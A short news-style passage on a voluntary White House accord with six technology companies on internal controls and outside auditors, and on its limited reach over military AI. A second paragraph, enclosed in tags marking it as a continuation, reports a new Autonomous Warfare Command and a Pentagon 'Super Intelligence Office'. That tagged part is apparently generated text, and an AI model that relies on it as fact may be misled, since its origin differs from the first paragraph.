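On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and concerns how the companies supervise themselves, so it does not limit what the armed forces may field. It could help indirectly if auditors found a dangerous fault in a model and told the Pentagon before the model went into service.

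Hegseth signed the counter-drone memo the day before the accord, and the day after it he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Trump's preferred term for AI now also appears in the name of the department's Super Intelligence Office. The office's job is to put AI tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale" and to create an "SI-First" military, according to its announcement in Soldier Systems (2026).
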